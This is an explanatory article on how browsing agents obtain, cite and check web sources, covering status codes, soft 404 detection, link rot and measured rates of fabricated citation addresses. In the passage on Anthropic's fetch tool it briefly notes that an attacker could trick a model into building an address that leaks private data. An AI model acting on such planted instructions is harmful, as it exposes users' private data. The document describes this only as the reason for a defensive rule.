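# How browsing agents can verify that a cited source exists and is authentic

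## How a browsing agent finds, reads and cites a source

A browsing agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and writes answers that cite them. ChatGPT and Claude do this when they look something up for a user, as do "deep research" products, which write long reports with many links. A citation is usually a web address attached to a claim, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) also counts bibliographic references and quoted snippets that the model offers as support. Readers tend to treat a citation as evidence that a document exists, that it comes from a known publisher and that it supports the claim. Any of these can be false even when the citation looks normal. How easily an agent can detect this depends partly on how it got the address.

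### From the question to the citation

The agent first decides whether to search. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude typically searches for recent events and current prices, and answers questions about established facts or mathematics directly. Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. When a model does not search, everything in its answer comes from what it retained from training, including any web address it prints.

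When the model does search, it turns the question into a query and passes it to a search engine. In Anthropic's example, a question about the birth of Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, becomes the short query "claude shannon birth date". Harder questions take several rounds of searching. In chat logs that 613 users donated to Amani and colleagues, later queries grew more specific, adding exact dates, places and names, and took more and more of their terms from earlier results.

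The search engine returns a list of entries, each with an address, a title and usually a snippet, which is a passage of text from the page. The amount of text varies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a search operation that returns extracts and a separate fetch operation that returns the page text. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how agents distribute their citations, used a search tool that returned up to 10,000 characters of page text per result, enough to hold many articles whole. Amani and colleagues counted about 14 addresses per query in ChatGPT and about 5 in the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and in Grok, xAI's chatbot, but did not appear in Claude's. So an agent picks its sources from a small pool that its provider's search engine has already selected.

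Next the agent may open a page, which means that a tool downloads the page, extracts its text and passes the text to the model. OpenAI documents that its models can search, open a page and find text within a page. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes an open research agent with the same three actions. The agent's "find" action matches exact strings, so it can locate a name or a figure in a long document without scanning all of it.

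The text that a model reads can differ from the page that a reader sees on clicking the link, for several reasons. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, in a version written for the Claude 4.6 models, the tool cuts off documents above a length limit that the developer sets. It may also return a stored copy older than the live page, although it records the time of retrieval. The tool performs a static fetch, which downloads the page's code without running the scripts in it. Many sites use scripts to load their text, so a static fetch of them can return almost no text. A rendered fetch, which loads the page in a real browser, avoids this problem but takes more time and computing.

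Then the model writes its answer and attaches the citation. In the Shannon example, the answer gives his birth date (April 30, 1916) and birthplace (Petoskey, Michigan), and the citation includes the Wikipedia article's address, its title and an excerpt of at most 150 characters. The excerpt contains the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey. This isn't an error, but even in a provider's showcase example, a reader has to open the article to confirm the birthplace.

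Larger systems divide the work, so the model that writes the report may never have seen the pages it cites. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, the writer works from a plan, one-page notes by several "researcher" sub-agents and a numbered list of web addresses. A sentence in the final report can be based only on a title in that list.

### Where the address comes from

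At the last step the agent can attach the address of a page it opened, the address of a search result it left unopened, or an address from memory. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, counted how many of the links in agents' reports the agents had opened while working. These are their figures for one set of 65 research questions:

| System | Links cited | Links opened | Share opened |
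|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST (open research agent) | 294 | 217 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 611 | 169 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 496 | 95 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,458 | 34 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,277 | 12 | 1% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 1,082 | 5 | 0.5% |

Five of these six systems therefore usually cite search results without opening them. How much this matters depends on how much of the page's text came with the result. Luna's snippets had a median length of 585 characters, so for most of its citations the model had seen roughly a paragraph. Anthropic encrypts the result text in its output, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the Claude models saw, though they may have received a good deal of each page without opening it. QUEST's high figure doesn't mean that it saw the full text of the pages it opened. A separate model reads each page and returns an extract chosen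 to fit the agent's stated goal, so QUEST can open a page and still miss a paragraph that conflicts with what it was looking for.

Addresses from memory are much rarer in products that search. Amani and colleagues estimate that they make up between less than 1% and 5% of cited addresses, depending on the platform. They call the figure approximate because outsiders cannot inspect what a model retained from training. An address from memory can be correct, out of date, or fabricated, meaning that the model made it up. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures, describes an out-of-date case in which the model gave the address of an official science page from its training data, but the government had since shut the site down.

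Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, a search or an earlier fetch. This is a security rule, because an attacker could otherwise trick the model into building an address that leaks private data. The rule also prevents Claude from using the tool to check an address it remembers until the user or a search supplies the same one. Claude can still include the address in its answer without checking it.

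A model may also write an answer from memory and then look for a retrieved passage that agrees with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls such citations "post-rationalized". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by replacing a fact, such as a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that gave the false date had relied on the passages, and one that gave the original date had relied on memory. In the four larger models they tested, answers from memory carried citations about as often as answers from the passages did.

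The experiment used small open models that were given their passages, so it does not establish how often a large browsing agent does the same. The behavior also matters less to a reader who only wants to confirm a fact, since a document that contains the fact is evidence for it however the agent found it. But an agent that looks for agreement will tend to pass over documents that disagree.

### Requests, responses and status codes

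A web address such as https://news.example.org/2026/report has two parts that matter here. The host, news.example.org, identifies a server, and the path, /2026/report, identifies one page on it. When a browser or a fetch tool requests the address, it first looks up the host. If no such host exists, the attempt ends there, with no response at all. Otherwise the server sends back a response, which consists of a three-digit status code and usually some content. Four codes come up constantly:

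- 200 means success, in the sense that the server treats the request as fulfilled. It is no guarantee of the right content. Some servers send a "page not found" notice with a 200, which engineers call a soft 404.
- 403 means that the server received the request and refuses to fulfil it. As Rao and colleagues point out, this often reflects a site that blocks automated visitors, and a person with an ordinary browser may read the page without trouble.
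- 404 means that the server exists but has not supplied the page. The page may have moved, the site may have deleted it, someone may have mistyped the address, or there may never have been such a page.
- 429 means that the visitor has sent too many requests in a short time. It carries no information about the page.

A server can also answer with a redirect, which sends the visitor to another address. After reorganising, a well-kept site redirects an article's old address to its new one. Other sites redirect every missing page to the home page, so the visitor gets a 200 status code and the wrong text. It therefore helps to keep the status code separate from the fetch outcome, meaning what the response contains.

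Agents often don't see a site's HTTP status code directly. When Anthropic's fetch tool fails to load a page, Anthropic's server still returns a 200 to the developer's program, with an error label in the body of the response. All HTTP errors get the same label, so a model may learn that a page was "not accessible" but have no way to tell whether the site refused the request or has no such page.

A web archive may still hold a page that has gone. Archives such as the Wayback Machine visit pages and keep dated copies, called archive snapshots. A snapshot shows what an address led to on a given day, so it can help identify a stale address, one that used to lead to a real page and no longer does. The lack of a snapshot is weaker evidence, because archives never reach many pages and cover some parts of the web far better than others. An archive can also store a soft 404 as if it were the page.

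Persistent identifiers help with the same problem from the publishing side. A persistent identifier is a registered number for a document, separate from the document's current address. Journal articles usually have a DOI, biomedical papers a PubMed ID, and many preprints an arXiv number. Each number has a record listing the title, authors and other details. Entering a DOI in a browser redirects to the document's current address. The DOI keeps working after a publisher moves its site, as long as the publisher updates the record and some organisation maintains the redirect service.

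### What a check can establish

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer, Huber and colleagues, 2026) splits citation checking into three tests: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether its content supports the claim. These tests are a sensible start, but they leave out who published the page and whether that publisher is reliable. A fuller list has seven questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

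- Does the address lead anywhere? A yes means only that some server answered.
- Does the response contain the document? The server may have answered with a login form, a test for human visitors or its home page. Even when an article does arrive, it may be a different one from the article that the citation names.
- Does the bibliographic record exist, and does it match? The title, authors, year and identifier have to belong together. Four real details from four different papers make a reference to nothing.
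- Does the document support the claim? To answer this the agent needs the relevant passage, which a snippet may not include. Support also comes in parts, as with Shannon's birth date and his birthplace.
- Is the publisher who it appears to be? A page on a lookalike domain, one that somebody chose so that readers would mistake it for another organisation's, can support a claim word for word.
- Was the page written with any care? A site can be entirely open about its name and owner and still publish thousands of machine-written articles that no editor has read.
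- Do other sources reach the same claim independently? Careful authors make mistakes, and ten pages that copied one sentence from each other amount to a single source.

A source that fails one check may still pass others. A publisher's site may refuse every automated request for a paper whose DOI record is in order, and a printed book may have no web address to test. *Verified Misguidance* would have given a science page on a closed government site its top mark for source quality if the server had still been running.

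## Web addresses that never existed

A language model writes a web address like any other text, one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment to fit the ones before it. Addresses are easy to imitate because they follow very regular patterns. A newspaper often puts the date and headline in the path, and a ministry may keep the same folder names for years. A model that has seen thousands of addresses from one site can produce another that looks right but has never existed.

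A model without a search tool can only produce web addresses from these patterns and its memory. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the addresses that models gave for medical questions. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes the measure as the share of generated addresses that return a valid webpage. For models without web access, that share was between 40% and 70%, according to Rao and colleagues' summary. Wu and colleagues looked up the failed addresses in the Wayback Machine and found few of them, so most had probably never existed. Models that could search did not invent addresses in that test.

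### Why a model with a search tool may still invent one

Larger tests suggest that models with a search tool invent web addresses less often but still occasionally do so, even though the tool gives them real ones. Nobody has established why, because outsiders can't see how commercial systems carry an address from the search results to the answer, so the explanations that follow are mostly hypotheses.

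Models sometimes answer partly from memory and recall the address from memory too. This could produce addresses that never existed, but recalled addresses usually work. In the ChatGPT logs that Amani and colleagues collected, 89% of the cited addresses that had not come from a search led to a page, compared with 86% of those that had. Most of the addresses that had not come from a search pointed to Wikipedia, where the address is mostly just the article's title and so is easy to get right.

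Rao and colleagues suspect that agents which work through many pages blend the patterns of the addresses they have retrieved, and that errors compound from one retrieval step to the next, but they did not test this. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The share of working links stayed between 92% and 100% and did not fall as the searches got longer. Blending might still occur, but it doesn't seem to increase with search length, at least in those two models.

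A third conjecture is that models invent references because developers now reward them for backing claims with retrieved sources. A model may learn that a good answer contains references, and keep producing them when it has no search tool. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level mathematics problems, compared open models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen with their successors, all without internet access. The 2026 models cited far more than the 2025 ones, and the number of fake references per answer rose in every pair.

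If a program copies the address from the search result into the citation, the model cannot get it wrong. The risk of a wrong address returns when a model types addresses into a long report as ordinary text.

### How the standard test works

Rao and colleagues published a small checking tool, urlhealth, which is 83 lines of Python. According to PyPI's *urlhealth* page (PyPI is the public index of Python packages), it handles an address as follows:

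1. It sends a HEAD request, which asks the server for the status code without the page itself.
2. If the server answers 405, 403 or 501, meaning that it rejects or does not support the request, the tool tries again with GET, the ordinary request for a page.
3. A 200 gets the label "live".
4. On a 404, the tool asks the Wayback Machine for a snapshot from any date. If there is one, the label is "dead", which corresponds to a stale address, and the tool returns the link to the snapshot. If there is none, the label is "likely hallucinated", meaning fabricated.
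5. Any other status code, or a failed connection, gets the label "unknown".

The distinction in step 4 is useful because stale and fabricated addresses need different repairs. An agent can replace a stale address with the snapshot or look for the page's new location. A fabricated address never had a page to recover, so the claim needs a new source.

The tool misses some invented addresses. If the model makes up the host as well as the path, the connection fails and the tool labels the address "unknown", although a nonexistent host is about the clearest sign of invention. The tool also labels an invented article "unknown" if the site blocks automated visitors with a 403. If a site answers every request with a 200, the tool counts an invented path there as live, a problem the next section covers.

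For their main measurements, Rao and colleagues used a broader rule than the tool's. They counted an address as non-resolving if the connection failed or the server returned any 4xx or 5xx code except 403, then looked it up in the archive. They could therefore have labeled a real address "fabricated" if its server was temporarily overloaded and the archive had no copy of the page.

### What Rao and colleagues measured

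The paper's first collection, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, with existing reports from 23 systems. The paper analyses ten of these systems, from three companies. It gives a total of 53,090 addresses for the collection, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number probably covers the whole benchmark.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Fabricated | Stale |
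|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
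| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Between 3% and 13% of addresses counted as fabricated, and between 5% and 18% did not resolve. Pooling the systems by type, Rao and colleagues report that 10.7% were fabricated for deep research agents and 4.8% for the eight models that search and answer. The deep research figure is weak evidence about such agents in general, because the sample includes only two and Gemini's supplies 73% of their addresses. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than the average of the simpler systems. Gemini's agent cited 113 addresses per report, so at its measured rate a typical report contained about 15 that counted as fabricated.

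The second collection, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered them and gave 168,021 addresses, of which 8.2% did not resolve. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Differences between fields were larger within a single model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

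However, Rao and colleagues took the ExpertQA addresses from the parts of each provider's output that list search results and sources, not from the text of the answers. Models leave out most of what a search returns (they cited between 11% and 40% in Amani and colleagues' experiments), so many of these 168,021 addresses may never have reached a reader. Rao and colleagues also don't report how many of the dead addresses in this collection were fabricated and how many were stale. The differences between fields are better read as a measure of how many dead pages the search engines return in each subject. The researchers suggest that medicine may do badly because guidelines change and health organisations often rebuild their sites.

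### Link rot and the missing snapshots

Web pages regularly disappear, a process known as link rot. The Pew Research Center (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, found that a quarter of the webpages that existed at some point from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible, and that 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone by 2023. Estimates of the speed vary widely. Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues (2003) found that about one link in 200 broke each week, a rate at which half the links in a collection would break in under three years. Studies of links in academic articles have put that half-life as high as 14 years.

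This matters for the DRBench figures because the addresses were tested some time after they were written. The benchmark came out in June 2025 and Rao and colleagues' paper in April 2026. If ten months passed in between, about 4% of valid addresses would have stopped working at a 14-year half-life, and about 19% at the 2003 rate. Some of those pages would have no snapshot, so the test would label them fabricated.

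Rao and colleagues call their rates of fabricated addresses conservative lower bounds, but they contradict themselves about gaps in the archive. They accept in a footnote that missing snapshots inflate the fabricated count, then write in the methods section that gaps deflate it. The footnote is right, because a real address looks invented if the archive lacks the page. Excluding 403 responses does lower the count, as do invented addresses that return a 200 and snapshots of error pages. The published rates therefore have errors in both directions, and the true rates could be lower.

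The paper's own stale rates allow a rough correction. Suppose the archive holds a fraction c of the real pages that have since vanished. For every c pages that the test correctly labels stale, it labels another 1 − c fabricated by mistake. Hence:

true fabricated share ≈ measured fabricated share − measured stale share × (1 − c) / c

Hennessey and Ge (2013) checked nearly 15,000 links in scientific abstracts and found that archives held 62% of the pages. With that archive coverage (c = 0.62), the fabricated share drops to roughly zero for both Claude models and OpenAI deep research, but only from 13.3% to about 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research. Coverage may well be better now, and if c is 0.8, the first three are near 2% and Gemini's agent is at 12%. The low end of the 3–13% range therefore depends heavily on archive coverage, which nobody measured for these addresses, while the high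 end stays well above zero at either value.

The correction doesn't change the rates for the four GPT models, because they had no stale addresses. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that these models write addresses without reference to their search results. That may be right, but the four models had only about 110 failed addresses between them, and it is odd that none had a snapshot. The lookup itself may have failed. Some products add a tracking tag to the end of an address, and an archive may have stored the page under the plain version. Gemini sometimes returns a proxy address that redirects to the real page, and an expired proxy address would look the same as an invented one. *Verified Misguidance* resolved redirects and stripped tracking tags before fetching any pages. Rao and colleagues describe no such step, so it's hard to know how much these problems contribute to the GPT and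 Gemini rates.

### The addresses that remain unknown

In the ExpertQA baseline, the tool labelled 5,898 of 29,384 distinct addresses (20%) "unknown". More than half of these were 403 responses and about a quarter were 429s. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 with a rendered fetch. In that sample, 32% showed a full page, 57% showed a paywall, bot check or similar barrier, and 11% were dead.

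The researchers add the first two groups together and report that 89% were not dead. This shows that the sites were running, but not that the documents exist. Many sites block suspected bots before looking for the page, so a site can return the same response for a real article and an invented one. The audit confirmed a page for about a third of the sample and left more than half undecided.

The results for each code are more useful to an agent than the total:

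| Original response | Sample | Full page | Barrier | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 403 (refused) | 383 | 15.9% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
| 429 (too many requests) | 110 | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Connection error | 65 | 21.5% | 30.8% | 47.7% |
| Other | 42 | 19.0% | 4.8% | 76.2% |

A request that returns a 429 is almost always worth retrying later, while a failed connection is good reason to doubt that the address is real. A 403 gives little evidence either way, so the agent needs another route to the document, such as its DOI record.

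Sites refuse automated fetches so often that an agent can't treat every failed fetch as a warning sign. *Verified Misguidance* reports an attempt to download all 396,670 distinct addresses that ten systems had cited. A rendered fetch that obeyed each site's rules for automated visitors got usable text from 58.3% of them. Bot blocking, pages that need scripts, and formats such as PDF caused most of the failures. Forums and question-and-answer sites failed most often and news sites least. An agent that dropped every citation it couldn't fetch would lose many real ones.

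### Models released in 2026

Rao and colleagues tested only systems from 2025 or earlier, and newer measurements show much lower rates. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked whether each cited link returned accessible content. GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks, while 97.2% of links worked for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study did not separate fabricated addresses from stale ones, and it also counted paywalls and timeouts as failures. Fabricated addresses that return an error therefore make up at most about 3% of links for Opus 4.6 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and probably far less. Two open-weight models did worse, with 83.9% for OSS-120B and 80.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and both often failed to produce a cited report at all.

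Amani and colleagues used a version of Rao and colleagues' test that checks the archive only after a 404 or a 410 (the code for a permanently removed page). In their experiments with 2026 models, the test labelled 0.1% of the addresses cited by Grok-4.3 as fabricated, 0.2% for GPT-5.3-chat and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Even these low figures are probably too high, because the test labelled some addresses as fabricated even though the search tool had returned them. Amani and colleagues recorded the tool's results, which included all 6,790 addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited. The test labelled 121 of these as fabricated, but the model can't have made them up. Across the three models, only one address out of 11,730 was both labelled as fabricated and missing from the search results.

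The donated chats show the same pattern on a larger scale. In ChatGPT, the test labelled 2.0% of the addresses from search results as fabricated, compared with 1.0% of those from memory. Across all four platforms, about 97% of the addresses labelled fabricated came from the search tool. Amani and colleagues take this to mean that both kinds of citation include hallucinations. It is more plausible that most of these addresses led to real pages that the archive had never copied, and that the pages had since disappeared or returned a 404 to an automated visitor. Some of the chats were years old, so there had been time for pages to disappear.

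An agent's own log of search results is better evidence than the Wayback Machine of whether the model invented an address. If the search tool returned the address, the model did not invent it, even if the archive has no snapshot. The model very probably did invent an address that is missing from the log, returns a 404 and has no snapshot. Before comparing addresses, a program has to strip tracking tags and follow redirects, or it will treat two forms of the same address as different.

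None of this applies to bibliographic references, which a model can produce without a web address. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 35.3% of the references from five models first released in 2026 were fabricated.

### Letting the agent check its own addresses

Rao and colleagues also gave urlhealth to the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions and could check and replace citations over several rounds. Claude and GPT-5.1 could call the tool while they searched. Google's interface did not allow searching and calling the tool at once, so Gemini wrote its answer first and checked it in a separate turn. Claude typically took four rounds and the others two.

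In the paper's headline figures, the share of non-resolving addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The final shares are different in the paper's detailed table, where the "dead" and "likely hallucinated" rows add up to 2.4% for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. The table's percentages are shares of all the addresses each model proposed. The headline figures may cover only the addresses left in the final answers, but the researchers don't reconcile the two. Gemini's reduction is 79-fold by the headline figures but about 9-fold by the table.

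The starting figures appear to come from the ExpertQA baseline, and so from lists of search results, whereas the later figures count addresses that the model proposed for its answer. If so, part of the improvement comes from comparing two different things. The large "unknown" group also remained, at 10% of addresses for Gemini and about 20% for the other two. A model can appear to fix a flagged address by replacing it with one on a site that blocks bots. Still, all three ended with few confirmed failures, and the check takes only a couple of web requests per address.

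In an early trial, a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool, received the warnings and then proposed the same flagged addresses again, for up to 14 rounds. In the end, 7.5% of the addresses in its answers were not live, and 48 fabricated ones remained. Rao and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that is competent with tools. Alternatively, the program that runs the agent can delete any address that the tool has flagged, or accept citations only to pages that the agent has opened.

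## Pages that load but do not contain the source

Tools like urlhealth label an address "live" when the server returns a 200. The server's software sets the status code separately from the text it sends, and the protocol does not check that the two match, so an agent that trusts the label may cite a page it never received. To find out how often this happens, Zhang fetched 10,307 addresses in October 2026 and examined the responses (*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, 2026).

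### What can arrive with a 200

Zhang sorts responses into seven types according to what a reader could use. The table gives the counts for the 4,560 responses that had a 200 status in a static fetch. Of these, 172 came from addresses that Zhang made up as a test, so the counts do not give rates for ordinary pages.

| Type | Example | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An article, a product page, a listing | 3,575 |
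| Empty shell | A product grid that shows only "Loading" | 354 |
| Error or substitute page | The site's home page in place of an article | 341 |
| Bot check | A puzzle for human visitors | 159 |
| Block page | A notice that the site does not serve the visitor's country | 83 |
| Parked domain | A hosting company's placeholder | 27 |
| Consent wall | A privacy notice in front of the article | 21 |

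Most error and substitute pages are soft 404s, often the site's home page, as Google's *Farewell to soft 404s* (2008) noted. Some owners set them up deliberately to be friendlier to lost visitors, but Google's current documentation also lists accidental causes, such as a broken database connection. Google leaves these pages out of its search results when it recognises them, so an address from a search engine that does this has already passed some check that an address from the model's memory has not.

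Many modern sites return empty shells because the server sends the same small file for every address, and a script in that file reads the path, requests the article and displays it. A static fetch doesn't run the script, so it gets a menu and a footer at best. The same design produces soft 404s, because the server has already sent a 200 status code by the time the script finds that the article doesn't exist. Google's *Understand the JavaScript SEO basics* says that meaningful status codes can be "impossible or impractical" on such sites.

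Bot checks and block pages usually come from security services that screen a site's visitors. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) loaded 10,000 of the most popular sites in four automated browser set-ups. Between 7% and 15% of the sites answered with a 403, 429 or 503, depending on the browser. The researchers counted any code in the 200s as a success, so these figures leave out refusals that came without an error code. A fetch tool can recognise challenge pages from Cloudflare, the largest of these services in that study, by their "cf-mitigated" header, without interpreting the text. Blocks by Akamai, a competitor, are harder to recognise, since 103 of the 110 Akamai sites that blocked at least one browser sent nothing that identified the company.

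Even a refusal with an error code can mislead. In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) searched for refusal messages in a late-2023 collection by Common Crawl, which copies large parts of the web for public use, and found them under 31 different status codes. Of the sites that refused with a 429 (too many requests), 40% did so persistently, so waiting alone may not help. Rao and colleagues reopened their 429 pages with a rendered fetch, and an agent that retries should probably do the same.

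The last two types are rarer. A consent wall hides the article until the visitor accepts cookies or a privacy notice. A parked domain shows a placeholder or advertising in place of a former or future site. Often an organisation has let its registration lapse and somebody else has bought the name, so an old citation now leads to a page the organisation doesn't control.

Zhang's types describe what the client received, regardless of the site's motives. If a site deliberately shows agents a different text from the one people see, that text would count as content.

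### Asking for a page that cannot exist

The classic way to detect a soft 404 is to ask the same server for a page that certainly doesn't exist and check whether the server responds the same way. Bar-Yossef, Broder and colleagues (2004) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Sic Transit Gloria Telae*.

1. Request u and follow any redirects, up to 20. Record the final address, the number of redirects and the text. If the host doesn't exist, the server takes more than 10 seconds to respond, the redirects form a loop, or the server returns a 403, 404, 410 or any 5xx code, u is dead.
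2. Make a second address, r, from the folder that contains u and 25 random letters. Request r in the same way.
3. If r fails, the server reports missing pages correctly. Since u succeeded, u is alive.
4. If u is the site's home page, assume that it is alive.
5. If u and r took different numbers of redirects, u is alive.
6. If they took the same number and ended at the same address, u is a soft 404.
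7. If they ended at different addresses but the texts are nearly identical, u is a soft 404.
8. Otherwise u is alive.

The random address almost certainly does not exist. In a folder with N files, the chance of hitting one of them is at most N / 26^25, or about 4 in 10^30 for a million files.

An agent might request the invented address https://www.example.org/reports/2025/river-survey.html and get a 200. It then requests https://www.example.org/reports/2025/hqzkvmatwpxeorbnqjdluycfs and gets another 200. The server evidently doesn't report missing pages in this folder, so the first 200 is no evidence that the survey exists. Neither request was redirected and the final addresses differ, so the remaining check is to compare the two pages' texts.

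Bar-Yossef and colleagues compared texts by their overlapping runs of words. Ware, Klein and Nelson (2011), in *An Evaluation of Link Neighborhood Lexical Signatures to Rediscover Missing Web Pages*, used a simpler measure, the Jaccard coefficient. It is the number of distinct words that two pages share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two pages together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

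If the supposed survey page has 120 distinct words and the random page has 118, with 115 in common, then together they have 120 + 118 − 115 = 123 distinct words, so J = 115/123 ≈ 0.93. This is above the 0.9 threshold that Ware and colleagues set, so the survey page is a soft 404. The pages may differ in a few words because the error notice repeats the requested address, which is one reason not to require identical texts.

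A real survey might have 640 distinct words and share only the 95 words of the site's menu and footer with the random page. Then J = 95/(640 + 118 − 95) ≈ 0.14, and the address counts as alive. If both requests had been redirected once to the home page, the agent could have stopped at step 6 without comparing any text.

The algorithm requires r to be in the same folder as u because of sites like IBM's, which returned a proper 404 for a missing page at the top level but sent visitors to the American home page if the missing page was in the /us folder. Ware and colleagues also tried a random path at the top level and required both comparisons to exceed the threshold, a rule that would have missed the IBM case. The algorithm also counts redirects, which helps on sites like Eurosport's German one, where a real address led to a page after two redirects and a nonexistent address led to the same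 page after three.

Step 4 of the test has a known weakness. Many home pages redirect to the same place as a missing page would, so the algorithm has to exempt home pages, and it therefore accepts the home page of a parked domain. Bar-Yossef and colleagues describe buyers who re-register a dead site's name and redirect its visitors to their own site to profit from the old owner's publicity. The test usually catches deeper addresses on a parked domain, because the random path normally leads to the same placeholder.

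Checks for missing pages can also fail to catch pages that need a login. *Quantifying Orphaned Annotations in Hypothes.is* (Aturban, Nelson and Weigle, 2015) compared pages with the response to a random path, using a threshold of 93% identical content, to find those that return a 200 but are missing or need a login. The comparison missed a page from an online book that hid the text from anyone who hadn't signed in, presumably because the rest of the page was too different from that response.

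A static fetch can't distinguish a real article from a random path if a site sends every automated visitor the same bot check or returns the same empty shell for every address. Step 7 then marks the article as dead, although the agent has learned only that it doesn't have the document. The agent needs a rendered fetch or another route to find out more. Step 1 has the same flaw because it treats a 403 as proof that a page is dead.

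In 2004, Bar-Yossef and colleagues took 1,000 random pages from a recent crawl and found that 456 were already dead. The other 544 contained 1,244 dead links, of which 205 (16%) were soft 404s, which return a success code even though the page is missing, so a checker that looked only at status codes would have passed them.

### How often a 200 is not the page

Zhang fetched pages from six groups, five of which are samples of sites, 1,507 in all. Three of these samples cover different ranks in Tranco, a list of the most popular websites. Another consists of popular sites that offer their pages in Markdown, a plain-text format that suits language models, and the fifth draws on the "llms.txt" files in which some sites list pages for language models to read. The sixth group is the 4,795 addresses behind a set of claims in ExpertQA, the collection of expert questions that Rao and colleagues also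 used. Zhang also requested two random paths on each of the 1,507 sites. In total, there were 7,293 real pages and 3,014 random ones.

Zhang fetched each real page twice, once statically and once rendered, and used the rendered copy as the reference. A page's "retention" is the share of sentences and numerical facts in the rendered copy that also appear in the static copy. Zhang counted a static response with a 200 status as unusable if it was not classified as content, or if it looked like content but its retention was below one half.

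| Group | Pages | Answered 200 | Unusable among those | Sites that answered a random path with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in llms.txt files | 595 | 90.6% | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| Sites that offer Markdown | 186 | 91.4% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Tranco top 10,000 | 631 | 69.4% | 26.3% | 13.3% |
| Tranco 10,001–100,000 | 622 | 66.1% | 20.9% | 13.7% |
| Tranco 100,001–1,000,000 | 464 | 71.1% | 16.4% | 13.1% |
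| Sources cited in ExpertQA | 4,795 | 52.1% | 23.2% | not tested |

Overall, 60.2% of the real pages returned a 200 to the static fetch, and 20.9% of those were unusable. The llms.txt links did best, partly because Zhang sampled only links that an earlier survey had found to work. On the popular sites, the usual problem was a shell or a page with most of its text missing. Bot checks and block pages mostly affected cited sources, where they made up 8.2% of the successful responses. Two thirds of these came from the document site Scribd and the academic publishers MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer, so an agent that cites many journal articles will do much worse than the average.

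The 20.9% is probably too high. It rests on labels from a DeepSeek model, which read each page's address, title and first 3,000 characters. Zhang had Claude review 300 responses from a held-out fifth of the data without seeing DeepSeek's labels. The unusable share of that fifth was 25.5% by DeepSeek's labels and 20.0% by Claude's (95% confidence interval 13.3% to 27.7%). Claude's figure is close to the overall 20.9% only by coincidence. The held-out pages were worse than average, partly because they included all 36 of the MDPI pages, 35 of which DeepSeek labelled unusable. If DeepSeek overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, the share for all pages would be about 16%.

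Zhang also labelled 60 of the reviewed pages by hand, without seeing either model's labels. Zhang and Claude agreed on usability for 47 of the 57 pages that could be decided, or 82.5%. They then discussed the ten disagreements and settled on Claude's label each time. Since Claude took part in the discussion, the 82.5% is the better guide, though six of the disagreements arose because Zhang had judged the rendered or live page instead of the static text. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for usability but only 0.26 for the type of failure. The total number of unusable pages is therefore more reliable than its breakdown into shells, bot checks and other types.

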